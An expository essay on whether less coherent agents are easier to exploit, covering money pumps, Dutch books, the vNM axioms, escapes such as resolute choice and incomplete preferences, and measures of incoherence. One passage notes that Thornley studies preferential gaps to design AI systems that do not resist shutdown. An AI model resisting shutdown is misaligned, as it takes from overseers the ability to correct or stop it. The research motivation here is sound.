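# Whether less coherent agents are easier to exploit, and whether coherence comes in degrees

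## Coherence, exploitation and the question

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose given what they want and believe, an agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy a few axioms. An old argument holds that a trader can take money from an incoherent agent and give nothing in return. The smallest case needs only three preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

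Suppose the drinker is holding the one-lump cup. A trader offers to swap it for the three-lump cup, and the drinker accepts. The trader then offers the two-lump cup for the three-lump cup, and the drinker accepts again. Finally, the trader offers the original cup back for the two-lump cup and a penny. The drinker prefers one lump to two by enough to pay the penny, so it accepts. It now has its original cup and a penny less, and the trader can begin again.

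A series of trades like this is a *money pump*. Each trade is acceptable to the agent when it is offered, but the whole series leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a Mr S. has cyclic preferences over three academic posts, with grander titles paired with lower salaries. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean charges the candidate $20 for each switch from one contract to the next, and after three switches the candidate is back at the first contract and $60 poorer.

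The pump needs a price small enough for the agent to pay. Gustafsson assumes that there always is one, reasoning that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* disputes this. It argues that payments of arbitrarily low value need not exist, and that a tiny chance of paying a dollar can't substitute for them because no physical device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. The objection seems right in principle, but it protects only an agent whose preferences are so weak that the smallest available price outweighs them. Foresight is a more practical defense. The drinker treated every offer as if it were the last, whereas an agent that saw the third trade coming would stop at the three-lump cup. However, Gustafsson constructs other sequences of offers that exploit even agents with foresight.

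If an agent with a cycle in its preferences loses money, then perhaps less coherent agents lose more, and the more coherent party to any trade gains what the other loses. It is harder to tell whether either claim follows than the coffee example suggests, and doing so requires a definition of coherence.

### The four axioms and what they prove

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between X and Y when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold.

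It compares *lotteries*, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might mean a 0.2 probability of staying dry and a 0.8 probability of getting wet. An outcome that is certain is also a lottery, with probability 1. The expression pX + (1−p)Z means a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

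A *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Bales introduces the calculation with money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility theory uses the same calculation with utilities instead of pounds, because people care about things other than money, and because a second £10,000 may matter less to someone than the first.

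The four axioms below are named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (vNM for short). An agent is *vNM-coherent* if its preferences over lotteries satisfy all four.

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find itself indifferent.
- Transitivity: for all X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Preferences line up in an order, as heights do.
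- Independence: for all X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
- Continuity: for all X, Y and Z, if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. The agent will give up a middling outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst if the odds are good enough, and will refuse the gamble if they are bad enough.

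The coffee drinker violates transitivity. It weakly prefers one lump to two and two to three, so transitivity requires it to like one lump at least as much as three. But it strictly prefers three lumps to one, which by definition means it doesn't like one at least as much as three.

Completeness is a substantive requirement, although it looks more like a formality than the other axioms do. Gustafsson's example is someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. This person prefers neither, and adding a penny to the apple tests whether they are indifferent. If they are, they will prefer the apple with the penny to the orange. If they still prefer neither, they have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

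The *vNM theorem* says that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all the outcomes. In words, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The proof constructs the utility function, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent ranks a week at sea best, a week at home worst, and a week in town in between. Set the utility of the sea at 1 and of home at 0. The axioms imply that there is some probability, say 0.6, at which the agent is indifferent between town for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the sea and a 0.4 chance of home. Town is then assigned a utility of 0.6. Now consider a lottery with equal chances of town and home. Independence,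 together with the other axioms, allows the gamble to replace town, so the agent values the lottery the same as a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the sea, with home otherwise. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, and that chance is its expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since the same preferences can be represented with any two numbers as long as the best outcome gets the larger one.

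The theorem does not concern losing money, and it involves no trader or sequence of offers. It also leaves open how the agent works inside. As Bales notes, one can model a system as an expected utility maximiser without supposing that it calculates expected utilities. Showing that an agent who violates an axiom can be made to lose money takes a further argument, a money pump for that axiom, and each pump relies on its own assumptions about what the agent foresees and how it chooses. Gustafsson thinks that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that falls just short of a money pump. Other philosophers reject some of these pumps.

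### Beliefs and Dutch books

Beliefs, like preferences, can be incoherent. An agent has *credal coherence* if its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and it updates them consistently as evidence comes in. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities.

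Suppose a racegoer believes to degree 0.4 that Archer will win, to degree 0.4 that Bramble will win, and to degree 0.7 that one of them will. Only one horse can win, so the last figure should be 0.8. A bookmaker sells the racegoer two bets for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if Archer wins and another that pays $1 if Bramble wins. The bookmaker then buys from the racegoer, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if either horse wins. The racegoer considers all three prices fair, but has paid 80 cents and received 70. If Archer or Bramble wins, the racegoer collects a dollar on one bet and owes a dollar on another. If a third horse wins, no more money changes hands, so the racegoer loses 10 cents whichever horse wins.

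This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together produce a *sure loss*, meaning a loss in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that, for any set of betting prices that breaks the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse theorem in 1955, that prices which obey the axioms allow no such set of bets, provided the bets are restricted in certain ways, such as being finite in number.

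Dutch books and money pumps are similar, and Gustafsson treats Dutch book arguments as money-pump arguments about beliefs. Writers on AI often say that an agent which violates the vNM axioms will get "Dutch-booked", but this confuses incoherent preferences with incoherent beliefs. The vNM axioms constrain only how an agent ranks lotteries whose probabilities are given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted these probabilities as objective chances, whereas later theorists such as Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey interpreted them as the agent's degrees of belief. The coffee drinker could have flawless beliefs, since nothing in its three trades is uncertain. The racegoer could follow all four axioms when ranking every lottery with known odds and still have incoherent beliefs about horses.

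"Sure" is also slightly misleading, because the loss is certain only if the agent places the bets and someone settles them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, can refuse to bet, and would make a sure gain if someone placed the same bets with it in the opposite direction. Gustafsson's money-pump argument concerns what rationality requires, and he expressly does not claim that pumping situations are likely to arise or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. His argument is therefore much more useful to a philosopher of rationality than to anyone who wants to predict which of two agents will end up richer, because that depends on which traders are around and what they offer.

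### Two senses of exploitation

Bales counts an agent as exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something it values. This is close to exploitation in the *narrow* sense, which means extracting a sure loss through trades the agent accepts because of the structure of its preferences or beliefs. Exploitation in the *broad* sense means gaining at an agent's expense by any means, including better information, bargaining power, threats or deception.

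If a landowner sells a field cheaply to a buyer who knows there is oil under it, the landowner is a victim only in the broad sense and may satisfy every axiom in this section. Gustafsson deliberately excludes such cases by requiring that the agent in a compelling money-pump argument know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

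Narrow exploitation does not require bad intent either. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, starts with an ice-cream seller who money-pumps a customer with cyclic preferences, and then replaces him with a kindly old man who only wants people to have the ice cream they prefer and asks for a token fee of their own choosing. The customer still ends up with less money and no better ice cream because of her preferences.

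The two senses are easy to confuse in discussions of competition, because well-informed and powerful parties often get the better of others, and it is natural to assume they are also more coherent. A gain that comes from information or power would be available even if the loser were perfectly coherent, so it is not evidence for a claim about incoherence. From here on, "exploitation" without qualification has the narrow sense.

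### Three claims in one

People who study advanced AI took up these questions because of an argument that highly capable systems will avoid being exploited and will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers. To that extent, their behaviour would be predictable before anyone has built them. Some add that when AI systems trade and compete, the more coherent ones will profit from the less coherent.

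That second thought, the graded version of the argument, consists of three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

The first is that coherence has degrees. The vNM theorem doesn't define any, since an agent either satisfies the four axioms or doesn't. Degrees therefore require a separate measure, and there are several candidates. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav draws preferences over outcomes that are certain as a diagram of arrows, and repairs them by finding the cycle-free diagram that differs from it least. The size of the repair could measure how incoherent the agent was. For the coffee drinker, reversing any one of the three arrows is enough. It is less clear how to compare different kinds of fault, for example whether one cycle is worse than ten preferential gaps.

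The second claim, that the loss a trader can extract rises with the degree of incoherence, does not follow from the first. The coffee drinker and the candidate in the dean's office both have preferences that form a ring of three options, and the same single reversal would repair either ring. Yet one loses a penny a round and the other loses $60. The total loss also depends on the number of rounds. *Money pumping*, an essay on the axioms, reserves the term "strong money pump" for a series of trades that returns the agent to exactly the assets it began with. The trader can then repeat the series, a penny at a time, until the agent runs out of cash or its preferences change. The total then depends on how much cash the agent has and how long its preferences last, and may have little to do with how many preferences would need to be reversed.

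The third claim is that the exploiter profits *because* it is the more coherent party. But the coffee trader needed only three cups of coffee, a customer willing to trade, and the knowledge that the customer's preferences were circular. The trader's own preferences didn't matter, and they could be circular too. Sometimes the necessary knowledge is hard to get. If a Dutch book depends on a logical truth so complicated that no bookmaker has worked it out, the agent's beliefs are incoherent but nobody is in a position to exploit them.

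## Which violations of the axioms let a trader extract a sure loss

The coffee trader's three trades worked because the customer never looked ahead. The same trades fail against other customers, so whether an agent loses money depends on how it handles a sequence of offers as well as on which axiom it breaks. A *naive* chooser considers each offer without predicting its later choices. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts them by working out what it would do at the final offer, treating that choice as fixed when it considers the offer before, and continuing back to the start (backward induction). A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan at the outset and keeps to it, even at points where it would choose differently without the plan.

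Some naive choosers make plans. Gustafsson distinguishes the myopic agent, which treats every choice as the only one it will make, from an agent that picks a good overall plan but never asks whether it will carry the plan out. This kind of planning doesn't keep the coffee drinker from losing money. The agent compares all the cups it could end up with and rules out one lump less a penny, because one lump for free is better. It may settle on the two-lump cup instead. But once it holds that cup, one lump for free is no longer available, so it pays the penny to switch to one lump.

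### Cycles and transitivity

The plain money pump around the coffee drinker's cycle works only on an agent that never looks at the whole sequence of offers. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection, and Gustafsson agrees. A sophisticated drinker makes the first swap, refuses the next because it would lead to having one lump and a penny less, and pays nothing.

To exploit a sophisticated drinker, the trader has to ask for the money first. The drinker holds the one-lump cup and knows the whole schedule of offers in advance:

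1. Pay a penny and keep the one-lump cup. The trader then leaves.
2. If the drinker refuses, swap the one-lump cup for the two-lump cup. The trader then leaves.
3. If the drinker refuses again, swap the one-lump cup for the three-lump cup.

If the drinker reached the three-lump offer, it would accept, because it prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the two-lump cup would therefore leave it with three lumps, and since it prefers two lumps to three, it would take the two-lump cup. Refusing to pay the penny would therefore leave it with two lumps. The drinker prefers one lump to two by more than a penny, so it pays. It could have kept the same cup for nothing by refusing all three offers.

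Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. An earlier design, in which the trader repeats any offer that the agent rejects, also exploits agents with foresight, but only if they expect to choose rationally even after making a mistake. The upfront version doesn't need that assumption because the drinker's first acceptance ends the game. If the drinker's preferences don't change when it becomes slightly richer or poorer, a longer schedule can use the same three preferences to make it pay over $1,000,000 for a cup it already has.

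The argument does assume that, at each step, the drinker looks only at what it can still get. All of Gustafsson's money pumps rely on this principle, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under it, whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.

One proposed escape, which Gustafsson attributes to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is *self-regulation*. The agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the possible results. The drinker would have rejected one lump less a penny, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still shows this refusal to be irrational. Ahmed answers that the self-regulating agent avoids exploitation whether or not it is irrational. Gustafsson sets this aside as irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cycles,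 but it is highly relevant to whether a trader can exploit the agent. Gustafsson also claims that a more elaborate scheme involving chance events makes self-regulating agents pay.

Even a successful pump against cycles doesn't establish transitivity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Bales's sources for the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, has defended transitivity with the plain version of the pump. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied that the pump establishes only *acyclicity*, which forbids A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Transitivity also forbids an agent from preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C or unable to compare them. An agent needs full transitivity to count as an expected utility maximiser.

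An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, is fairly easy to exploit. Suppose it starts with C. It pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The trader then offers C and one penny in exchange for A. Because the agent is indifferent between A and C, the extra penny is enough to make it accept. It now has C again and is a penny poorer.

Gustafsson gives a version that also works on sophisticated agents. Here A− is A less a penny. If the agent prefers A to B by more than a penny, it also prefers A− to B. If it is indifferent between A and C, it should prefer C to A−. Together with B ≻ C, these preferences form the strict cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B, so the Upfront Money Pump applies.

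A critic might say that the step from indifference to C ≻ A− assumes part of what it is supposed to prove, since it is itself a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson therefore offers another route. Divide the possible states of the world into three events and consider three gambles:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

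Suppose the agent strictly prefers A to B, likes B at least as much as C, and likes C at least as much as A. Then Gamble 1 is at least as good as Gamble 2 in every event and strictly better in one. The same is true of Gamble 2 over Gamble 3, and of Gamble 3 over Gamble 1. An agent that always prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better must therefore strictly prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1, which is a strict cycle.

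Neither route works if the agent cannot compare A with C. Gustafsson deals with that case by arguing separately for completeness, and he states that his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence in the vNM theorem all assume completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments are much weaker.

### Completeness and preferential gaps

Suppose an agent prefers an apple with a penny to the apple alone, but can't compare either option with an orange. If it starts with the apple and the penny, a trader can offer it the orange in exchange for both. The agent may accept, because it has no preference against the swap. The trader can then offer the apple alone for the orange, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It would then have the apple it started with, but not the penny.

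The agent may make both swaps, but its preferences don't require it to make either. Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and says it is a poor way to exploit an agent, because the agent might stop at the orange, and the trader will only have exchanged one fruit for another. But Yudkowsky says that when an agent cannot compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and he doesn't expect the agent to object.

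A sophisticated agent has a reason to object. If it gives up the apple and penny, it will end up with either the orange or the apple alone. It prefers neither to what it has, and one is definitely worse. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires such an agent to be cautious and refuse the first swap. He then designs a pump that exploits the caution. This time the agent starts with an apple and knows the following schedule:

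1. Pay one penny and keep the apple. The trader then leaves.
2. If the agent refuses, pay two pennies and keep the apple. The trader then leaves.
3. If the agent refuses again, swap the apple for an orange. The trader then leaves.
4. If the agent refuses that too, swap the apple for an orange and pay a penny.

The agent cannot compare the apple with the orange, even with a penny or two missing from either. At the last offer, it might therefore keep the apple or pay a penny for the orange. Refusing the earlier offer of a free orange risks ending up with the orange less a penny, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the free orange, so a cautious agent would take it. The two-penny offer is therefore a choice between the apple less two pennies and the orange, and the agent might take either because it cannot compare them. Refusing the one-penny offer thus risks a two-penny loss for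 no gain that the agent can recognise. The agent therefore pays the penny, though it could have kept the apple for free.

Thornley replies that an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, an agent with this policy will not accept the apple alone after giving up the apple with the penny. In the four-offer schedule, it will not pay two pennies after refusing to pay one, and it will not pay a penny for an orange after refusing the free orange. It ends up with the apple or the orange and has paid nothing.

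Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the policy ruled out an option Y, because Y is worse than some X that the agent turned down, and the only alternative was a Z that the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. A foresighted agent would therefore have taken X, since both later options were worse.

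From this and a survey of the usually cited results, Thornley concludes that there is no theorem that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse than it could have had. Unlike the vNM theorem, the Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics that Yudkowsky relies on, does concern such choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves the money pumps, whose assumptions one can reject.

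Gustafsson anticipates something like Thornley's policy. He considers a rule on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and accepts that his completeness pump would fail if rationality required the rule. He denies that it does, because the agent's only reason for refusing to pay a penny for an orange was that it could have one free, and by the last offer the free orange is gone. He may be right about rationality, but an agent that follows the policy, and expects to go on following it, keeps its penny whether or not rationality requires the policy. Bales suspects that the completeness argument succeeds when the aim is to model the behaviour of AI, although he doesn't defend this view in detail.

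Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops the escape more formally. It responds to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that preferential gaps lead agents to play dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if no series of trades can force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that were strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and chooses any plan that remains.

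Petersen's results cover myopic, naive and sophisticated agents. The agents' preferences need not be transitive, but they must satisfy *strong acyclicity*: if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. Without uncertainty, even a myopic agent of this kind is safe from forcing pumps. To avoid non-forcing pumps as well, it needs to follow Petersen's rule and plan ahead. Naive planning is enough without uncertainty, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent that follows the rule avoids these pumps even when the probabilities do depend on its plans.

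One main objection is that the policy needs a memory, because whether the agent should trade its orange for an apple depends on whether it earlier gave up an apple and a penny. An agent that responds only to the current offer cannot follow the policy, and one that loses its records becomes exploitable again. This is a real drawback for a simple system, but a small one for an agent that already keeps track of its dealings.

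The other objection is that the policy avoids the pump by making the agent act as if its preferences were complete, which makes it coherent in practice. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along, since both plans were open to it at the start. For agents that don't know what options may turn up, he proves that completion occurs only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options then limits how far it can go. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

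The dispute matters to Thornley because he wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which requires the gaps to affect behaviour. It matters much less to a trader, who gains nothing whichever side is right. Thornley points out that an agent can have any number of preferential gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. So if we measure incoherence by counting gaps, an agent can become far less coherent without becoming more exploitable.

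### Independence

Violations of independence can seem reasonable. One of Gustafsson's examples is someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they now risk getting nothing either way and might as well go for the larger prize. But the last two lotteries are the first two with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to each, and under independence such an addition should not reverse a preference.

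A trader could extract a sure loss from an agent that prefers A to B but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that gives A if a coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. The trader charges a penny to exchange this for a ticket that gives B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets C. If it lands heads, the agent gets B, and the trader charges another penny to exchange B for A. Either way, the agent ends up with what its original ticket would have given it, but has lost one penny on tails or two on heads.

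A sophisticated agent declines the first trade because it foresees that if it gets B, it will pay a penny to exchange B for A. The new ticket would therefore leave it with A less a penny on heads and C on tails, and the ticket itself costs another penny. The ticket it already has is better however the coin lands.

Gustafsson's pump for agents with foresight starts with the agent holding the other ticket, which gives B on heads and C on tails. Before the toss, the trader offers to leave if the agent pays a penny. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer A in exchange for B at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept, since it prefers A to B, so refusing to pay would leave it with an even chance of A or C. It prefers an even chance of B or C by more than a penny, so it pays. It could have kept its ticket for free by refusing both offers.

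This pump works only if the agent's preference reverses outright. An agent can also violate the independence axiom by preferring A to B while being indifferent between the ticket with A and the ticket with B. Gustafsson turns this into a reversal by replacing A with A−, which is A minus a penny. If the agent still prefers A− to B, but prefers the ticket with A to the ticket with A−, then by transitivity it must prefer the ticket with B to the ticket with A−, and the trader can proceed as before. The rest of the argument relies on completeness to rule out a preferential gap between the tickets.

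The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described four lotteries:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| L4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No expected utility maximiser could have both preferences. By themselves, they don't violate the version of independence in the vNM theorem, but they do violate a closely related one. Gustafsson therefore uses a separate money pump for these preferences. The agent has a ticket that gives L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer L4 for L3 or L1 for L2, at a price of two pennies, and the agent would accept either trade.

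But the trades don't improve the agent's prospects. The original ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a ticket that gives L4 on heads and L1 on tails. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will pay two pennies for the same prospects, so if the trader offers beforehand to leave for one penny, it accepts. The argument assumes only that the agent prefers to have more money when the prizes and odds are the same, an assumption cautious people accept as readily as anyone else.

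Conversely, satisfying independence gives an agent some protection. If such an agent exchanges one lottery for another that it prefers, then in at least one outcome of the draw it gets something better than the original lottery would have given it. *Money pumping* uses this to show that a trader cannot return the agent to its starting position in every outcome through trades that the agent welcomes or doesn't mind. However, critics have constructed infinite series of offers in which even agents that maximise expected utility lose out, though Gustafsson argues that those with foresight do not.

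### Resolute choice

A resolute agent can defeat all of the upfront pumps by planning to refuse every offer and then doing so. The coffee drinker keeps its one-lump cup when the trader offers three lumps, and the agent with the reversed preferences keeps B when the trader offers A.

Gustafsson distinguishes several ways an agent might stick to its plan and rejects each as a reply to money-pump arguments. If the agent still prefers A when it refuses A, it is choosing against its own preferences, which he considers irrational. If making the plan changes the agent's preferences, it has escaped only by giving up the preferences in question. In that case, he writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." If the agent makes itself unable to deviate, it has used an option the trader did not offer, and the trader could choose a situation in which that option is too expensive.

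The agent might instead care about keeping to its plan, or about not being pumped. Its options are then "A, having broken the plan" and "B, having kept it", rather than just A and B. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because what the agent could have had earlier is a sunk cost. He needs some such restriction, because otherwise any sequence of choices could count as rational if the outcomes were described in enough detail.

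*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects Decision-Tree Separability. It argues that an agent does better in some decision problems by considering branches it can no longer reach, an idea known in AI alignment as *updatelessness*. It also questions whether a trader can know what the options mean to the agent. Someone who pays to travel from city to city in a circle may want the journey rather than have cyclic preferences. The trader would have to find out what the agent really values before designing a pump, and an agent whose thinking the trader controls to that extent is in trouble with or without a pump.

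Gustafsson's replies seem strong as claims about what rationality requires, but they help the trader much less. An agent that chooses against its preferences, or that cares irrationally about sunk costs, still refuses the offer and keeps its money. If it changes its preferences to escape, it has become more coherent, but the trader hasn't profited from its earlier incoherence. So whether an upfront pump works on an actual agent depends on whether the agent keeps to its plans, which its preferences alone don't determine.

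### Continuity

Continuity is the one axiom for which nobody has a real money pump. In Gustafsson's example, an agent prefers two candy bars (A) to one candy bar (B), and one candy bar to sudden death (C), but will accept no risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. The agent therefore prefers B to every gamble between A and C, no matter how close to certain A is.

Bales shows what a trader could gain from this. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The trader offers to swap it for A−, which is A less a penny. The agent prefers A− to B, because a penny is worth less to it than the second candy bar, and it prefers B to the gamble. By transitivity it prefers A− to the gamble, so it accepts the swap for every p below 1. It will pay the same penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.01% risk of death.

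Bales calls this *quasi-exploitation* because the agent's loss is not guaranteed. The gamble might have killed the agent, and in that case the penny was worth paying. The trader is like an insurer who charges a fixed premium and can make the risk it takes on as small as it likes. These terms are very favorable to the trader, but some risk remains.

Gustafsson describes a mirror image, in which an agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of something much better. He finds this behaviour fanatical, but accepts that the principle against it may be less compelling than the principle against sure losses. He also cites a result by Kowalczyk suggesting that further search for a true money pump would be futile. An agent could rank lotteries by the probability of the worst outcome and look at the next worst only to break ties. If its preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive,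 this agent violates only the continuity axiom of vNM, and it can't be exploited in the narrow sense because no money pump can inflict a sure loss on it.

| Axiom violated | Pump | Assumptions needed | Way of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, by a strict cycle | Swaps around the cycle, with a payment at the end | A naive chooser | Foresight |
| Transitivity, by a strict cycle | A payment at the start to make the trader leave | A sophisticated chooser; Decision-Tree Separability | Resolute choice; perhaps self-regulation |
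| Transitivity, with A ≻ B ≻ C but A and C tied | Turn the tie into a strict cycle, then use the upfront pump | As above, and either that a penny breaks ties or that the agent prefers gambles that are never worse and sometimes better | Resolute choice |
| Completeness | Swap A+ for B, then B for A | An agent that happens to accept both swaps | Caution, or refusing anything worse than an option already turned down |
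| Completeness | Four offers that exploit caution | A cautious, sophisticated chooser; Decision-Tree Separability | Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down, which takes memory |
| Independence, by a reversal | A penny to exchange tickets, and another if B comes up | A naive chooser | Foresight |
| Independence, by a reversal or by Allais's preferences | A payment before the toss to make the trader leave | A sophisticated chooser; Decision-Tree Separability; for Allais's preferences, a dislike of the same odds with less money | Resolute choice |
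| Continuity | A fixed payment to avoid an arbitrarily small risk | Transitivity; a preference for A over B by more than the payment | None needed, since there is no sure loss |

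## Measuring incoherence in beliefs

The claim that less coherent agents lose more requires a way to tell which of two agents is less coherent. This is easier for beliefs than for preferences because degrees of belief are already numbers.

To measure how incoherent someone's beliefs are by their sure loss, we have to divide the loss by the size of the bets. The racegoer whose beliefs about Archer and Bramble didn't add up lost 10 cents on bets that paid $1. With the same beliefs, the racegoer would have lost $1 on bets that paid $10. The loss is proportional to the stakes, so it depends on how much the bookmaker wants to bet as well as on how incoherent the racegoer is.

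### Dividing the loss by the size of the bets

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Measures of incoherence* (2002) describes six ways to measure incoherence, building on two from their *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998). They call the incoherent agent, which posts prices, the "bookie", and the trader who exploits it the "gambler".

Suppose the agent posts a price p_i for each of several bets, where bet i pays X_i. The trader chooses a stake a_i for each bet, so the agent's total gain is Σ a_i(X_i − p_i). When the bets form a Dutch book, the guaranteed loss G is the smallest loss the agent could suffer. Dividing G by the combined size of the bets gives a rate of loss. The *rate of incoherence* is the highest rate the trader can achieve with any choice of stakes.

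Schervish and colleagues consider three ways of sizing a single bet:

- The bookie's escrow is the most the agent can lose on the bet.
- The gambler's escrow is the most the trader can lose on it.
- The neutral size is the stake itself.

If the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, the agent's escrow is 60 cents, the other side's escrow is 40 cents, and the neutral size is $1. The escrows have a practical meaning as deposits that would cover each side's worst result. Schervish and colleagues say they have found no such meaning for the neutral size.

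They then need a rule for combining the sizes of several bets. If they treated the bets as one big bet with a single deposit, the loss divided by the deposit could be the same for large and small losses. Suppose the agent also pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. It has paid $1.20 and will collect exactly $1, so a 20-cent deposit would cover its whole loss. The ratio is 1, but it would also be 1 if the agent had paid only 51 cents for each bet. Schervish and colleagues therefore require the combined size to depend only on the sizes of the separate bets. It must also double when every bet doubles, never fall when one bet grows, and never exceed the sum of the separate sizes. Of the rules that meet all their conditions, the sum rule gives the largest combined size by adding the sizes together, and the max rule gives the smallest by taking the size of the biggest bet.

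They work through a case in which an agent will pay 0.6 for a bet on an event and 0.6 for a bet on its complement. With a $1 stake on each, the agent loses 20 cents whatever happens. The neutral/sum rate divides this loss by $2, giving 0.1, and the neutral/max rate divides it by $1, giving 0.2.

Unequal stakes would give the trader a lower rate. If r is the smaller stake's share of the total, the guaranteed loss as a fraction of the total is 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r), or r − 0.4. A loss is guaranteed only if r is above 0.4, and the rate is highest when the stakes are equal and r is 0.5. With stakes of $1 and $1.20, for example, the trader is sure to gain only 12 cents, about 5.5% of the total.

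Equal stakes are also best for the trader under the four escrow rates, so the same two bets give six different scores:

| Size of each bet | Sum rule | Max rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie's escrow, 60 cents | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Gambler's escrow, 40 cents | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Neutral, $1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

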